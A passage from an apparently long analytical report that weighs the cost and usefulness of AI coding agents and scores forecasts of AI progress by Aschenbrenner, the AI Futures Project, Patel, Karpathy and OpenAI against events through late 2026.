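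The freelance projects give a rough idea of today's costs. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it always spent the full amount, each accepted project would cost about $950, because it fails at about five for each one it completes. Opus 4.8, with a limit of $50, would cost $600 per accepted project. Both figures are upper limits, since many attempts cost less, but they leave out the time a client would need to identify the good results. They are close to the $633 that the average project cost when a person did it. An agent would be good value only for a client who could tell in advance which projects it will do well.

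Cost matters less so far in ordinary programming. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If AI was responsible for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, as the 1.46-fold estimate implies, each additional one cost about $61, which is little compared with the cost of a programmer's time. But the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers used around $23,000 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices, iXBT reports, and few employers could pay that for an ordinary member of staff.

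### Which limits would a better agent remove?

A more capable agent could do more about some of the obstacles in these studies than about others. The answers in the table are judgements based on the evidence above.

| What holds the work up | Would a better agent help? |
|---|---|
| The result is below professional standard | Yes |
| The job depends on old code or unwritten local knowledge | Probably, if the agent could learn it |
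| People have more work to check than time to check it | Partly, if they could trust the work or an automatic reviewer |
| The firm hasn't learned to use its tools | Partly, since an agent that does whole jobs needs less reorganisation |
| A finished job costs too much | Only if the agent also used less computing or failed less often |
| Customers don't want more of the product | No |

The freelance projects and Epoch AI's tasks are the clearest evidence of missing abilities. The unused apps suggest, at least partly, a limit that no agent can remove. The purchasing committee does too, if it meets once a month for reasons unrelated to the quality of the comparison.

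Review is harder to classify, and probably matters most for whether there will be a jump. In the model of software production, better coding alone soon stops helping, but only as long as people still have to do the later stages. An agent whose changes needed no checking, or an AI reviewer as trustworthy as a good colleague, would let through all the work that had been waiting for review. Releases could therefore grow slowly now and still jump later, as in the chains of steps where better AI brought small returns until it could do the whole sequence.

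A company can also get past this stage without a better agent by checking less. The company that set out to double its output let nearly a third of its changes go in without human review. Its developers finished more work as a result, but the company won't know what it gave up until someone has to repair code that no person has read.

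## What have forecasters predicted, and how did it turn out?

In June 2024, when most people used AI only as a chatbot, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by the end of 2027 companies could hire an AI agent much as they would a remote employee. Judging a dated forecast like this means asking whether the capability arrived, whether it arrived on time, and whether it was as useful as the forecaster expected.

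### The drop-in remote worker

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, describes a "drop-in remote worker" that messages its colleagues, uses the company's software and works alone for weeks to finish a project. He argued that the models of 2024 were already smart enough to be much more useful, but a few fixable weaknesses held them back. The models mostly answered without thinking first, managed only short exchanges, couldn't operate a computer, had no long-term memory, and knew little about the person or company they worked for.

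OpenAI addressed the first weakness within three months, when it released o1-preview. The Salesforce project shows that an agent can now work for ten days with a person checking in once a day. Agents can also operate ordinary programs, though they still fail most two-hour tasks. Memory has improved less. Aschenbrenner suggested that a very long context window might be enough to onboard a model to a company like a new employee, but so far it hasn't been enough.

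He also expected models to gain a great deal from thinking longer. He estimated that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a few hundred thousand tokens would equal a working week or more. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an average of 224,000 tokens per OSWorld 2.0 task, or about 37 hours of thought at his rate. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours per task, and the model completed only a fifth of the tasks. Some of its tokens were commands rather than thought, but models evidently still need far more tokens than his conversion implies.

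His more unusual prediction was that much of the economic value could come in one jump, which he called a "sonic boom". He argued that early agents would need a lot of tedious work to fit them into a company's procedures, while a drop-in worker would need hardly any. The drop-in worker might therefore arrive before companies had made full use of the earlier agents.

Programming doesn't fit this account well. Coding agents became very valuable while they still needed frequent help, and Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about sixteenfold in the year to July 2026. Situational Awareness had predicted that economic value would grow tenfold every year or two, which was too low for this one company. Companies may have had less to integrate because programmers already kept their work in files an agent could read, with tests to check it. The account fits other work better, since OpenAI's heaviest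 business users get far more out of its models than typical ones do.

The jump Aschenbrenner predicted has not come early even in programming, because coding agents still fall short of his own description of a drop-in worker. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of tasks that take a person half a day or more. His predicted date is another year away.

### Taxes, and learning on the job

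In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel reported that two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. For example, a person would be able to tell an agent to do her taxes, and it would go through her email and shopping orders, write to anyone who owed her an invoice, ask her about doubtful expenses and file the return.

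With a few weeks left, this forecast looks too optimistic. The best agents still fail more than half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark that includes an expense claim with several of the same steps. Models now do well on short tasks, so Douglas and Bricken were closer to right about whether models could operate programs than about how reliably they would do it.

Patel bet against them. He gave even odds that by 2028 an agent would do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, and even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He said impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 would not prove him wrong, because the agent has to finish the whole week-long job. That requirement should make the tax forecast fairly easy to score.

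Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel hardly disagreed about when AI could do taxes. His median for AI that outperforms the best programmers was early 2028, and he thought doing taxes took about the same level of ability. But he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected automated programmers to speed up research. Their dates therefore differ mostly because they disagree about how fast automated research would go, and much less because they disagree about how hard memory is.

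Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more cautious. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said agents would need about a decade before they could work like an employee or an intern. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced that it had an AI intern.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have systems able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first target, by its own measurements.

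In the same announcement, OpenAI defined an intern as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may need, so an agent that finished one in ten three-day tasks, with someone correcting it every hour, could arguably qualify. The announcement's figures on interventions don't resolve this, because the longest tasks they cover take a person four to eight hours.

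The evidence of usefulness is better. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though the company notes that its computing power had also grown. By then the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and by October that had risen to $2,400.

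OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision. The target is vague enough that someone could claim today's agents already meet it. OpenAI could make it testable by requiring, for example, that agents finish 80% of month-long projects with no more than one human intervention a week, and by letting outside experts judge the results.

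### How a time horizon becomes a date

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes the numbers in its forecasts, so readers can work out what changes the predicted dates. Its first main milestone is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

OpenAI's research staff would typically trade 40% of headcount for their coding agents, whereas a company would give up all its programmers for an automated coder. The two measures are only roughly comparable, but today's agents seem to be some way from that milestone.

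The forecasters first decided what METR 80% time horizon an automated coder would need. Their model converts that horizon into effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and estimates when AI companies will reach it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

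For a simplified calculation of how much each change matters, suppose agents start with an 80% horizon of one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if horizons double every 5.5 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.6 | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 60 months | 44 months |

Lowering the requirement shortens the wait by six to nine months, and the faster doubling shortens it by 16 to 19. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project doesn't say how much of the change came from the lower requirement, and it had also added new models and switched to METR's newer tasks. On these figures, the faster doubling probably mattered more. Even a 44-month wait from April 2026 would end in December 2029, so his mid-2028 date also seems to depend on growth speeding up as AI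 takes over more of the research.

Kokotajlo seems to have concluded that if Opus 4.6 could already do so much with a horizon of hours, full automation would need a shorter horizon than he had thought. That inference is sensible, but it makes his one-year threshold a judgement about usefulness rather than a measurement. METR's data are then used to estimate when models will reach that threshold.

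By August the forecasters preferred other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their favourite alternative uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

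time to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which researchers find hard to measure.

| Current uplift | Where the number comes from | Automated coder, counting from August 2026 |
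|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's recent trial with developers | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average estimate by Anthropic's staff in April | September 2027 |

The trial probably understates uplift, as METR itself believes. The staff survey probably overstates it, because people tend to exaggerate how much time they save.

A third method extrapolates revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, and relies on a guess about how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to each one, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

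### The revisions of November 2026

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the coming years in enough detail to check their predictions. In August 2026, members of the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They thought its account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The group had wrongly expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026. They called their prediction that public attention to AI would rise their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase.

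Three months later, AI progress seemed ahead of the scenario. The main evidence was METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Their August model had put the chance of such a large contribution by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group.

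Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. At this milestone, which is more advanced than the automated coder, a company would rather rely on such systems alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland says his median for the superhuman researcher was previously around 2030. He and his colleagues also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

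That is a large revision to base mainly on one report about one company, especially as METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He also thinks forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing the same acceleration. Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also updated their forecasts after the report, so the dates Patel gave in 2025 may no longer reflect his view.

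Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from records of work inside OpenAI and Google, where agents handle much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* projected. But agents could speed up research by doing many short tasks while people still run the long projects. If so, METR's estimate and Naam's could both be right, and the forecasters would have to explain how agents will progress from short tasks to whole projects by the end of 2027.

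Ryan Greenblatt was too optimistic about 2025 and too pessimistic about 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about three hours that month, and agents passed eight hours between December and February. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

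### Capabilities, dates and consequences

Only a few of these forecasts can be scored so far. Patel's dates, the end of Karpathy's decade, and the forecast dates for the automated coder and OpenAI's automated researcher are all still in the future.

| Forecast | Due | Did the capability arrive? | On time? | Did usefulness follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour time horizon, which Greenblatt thought possible | August 2025 | Yes | Four to six months late | Yes, in programming |
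| OpenAI's research intern | September 2026 | Yes, by OpenAI's definition | Yes | Yes, inside OpenAI |
| Reliable computer use, from Douglas and Bricken | End of 2026 | On short tasks | Probably late | Little evidence so far |
| Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker | End of 2027 | In part | Not yet due | Much of the value came before it |

The forecasters were better at naming the important capabilities than at predicting when they would arrive. Aschenbrenner's 2024 list of AI weaknesses covers much of what people still discuss. But the forecasters' dates were months too early or too late, and they sometimes moved their median dates by years after a single new result.

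The consequences of new capabilities seem to have been hardest to predict. Aschenbrenner expected the largest gains to come only once an agent could work alone, but programmers paid for agents that still needed steering. Just before the surge in coding agents, Patel said that usefulness was growing slowly. Forecasters can extend a trend in test scores, but they have no comparable trend for how much steering customers will tolerate. This ranking is tentative because it rests on a handful of well-known forecasts, several of them graded by the people who made them.

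Making a forecast more detailed also makes it less likely to come true, a trade-off Lifland describes on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If a forecast contains five independent claims, each with an 80% chance, all five will come true only about a third of the time. OpenAI's definition of an intern was much easier to meet, so meeting it deserves less credit.

Even a detailed forecast can leave its date unclear. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. They therefore thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027, which readers could easily overlook in a scenario named after that year. Mowshowitz points out that forecasters who agree on a year may also mean different events, such as AI that takes over AI research or AI that can do every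 office job.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a prediction about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. By the end of 2026, it predicts, agents will complete half of the tasks that take a person years or even decades, but will reach 90% reliability only on tasks of hours or days. The forecast specifies the work, the success rate and the date, but it is also hard to check, because testing the longer tasks properly would require knowing how long a person takes to finish a job lasting several years.
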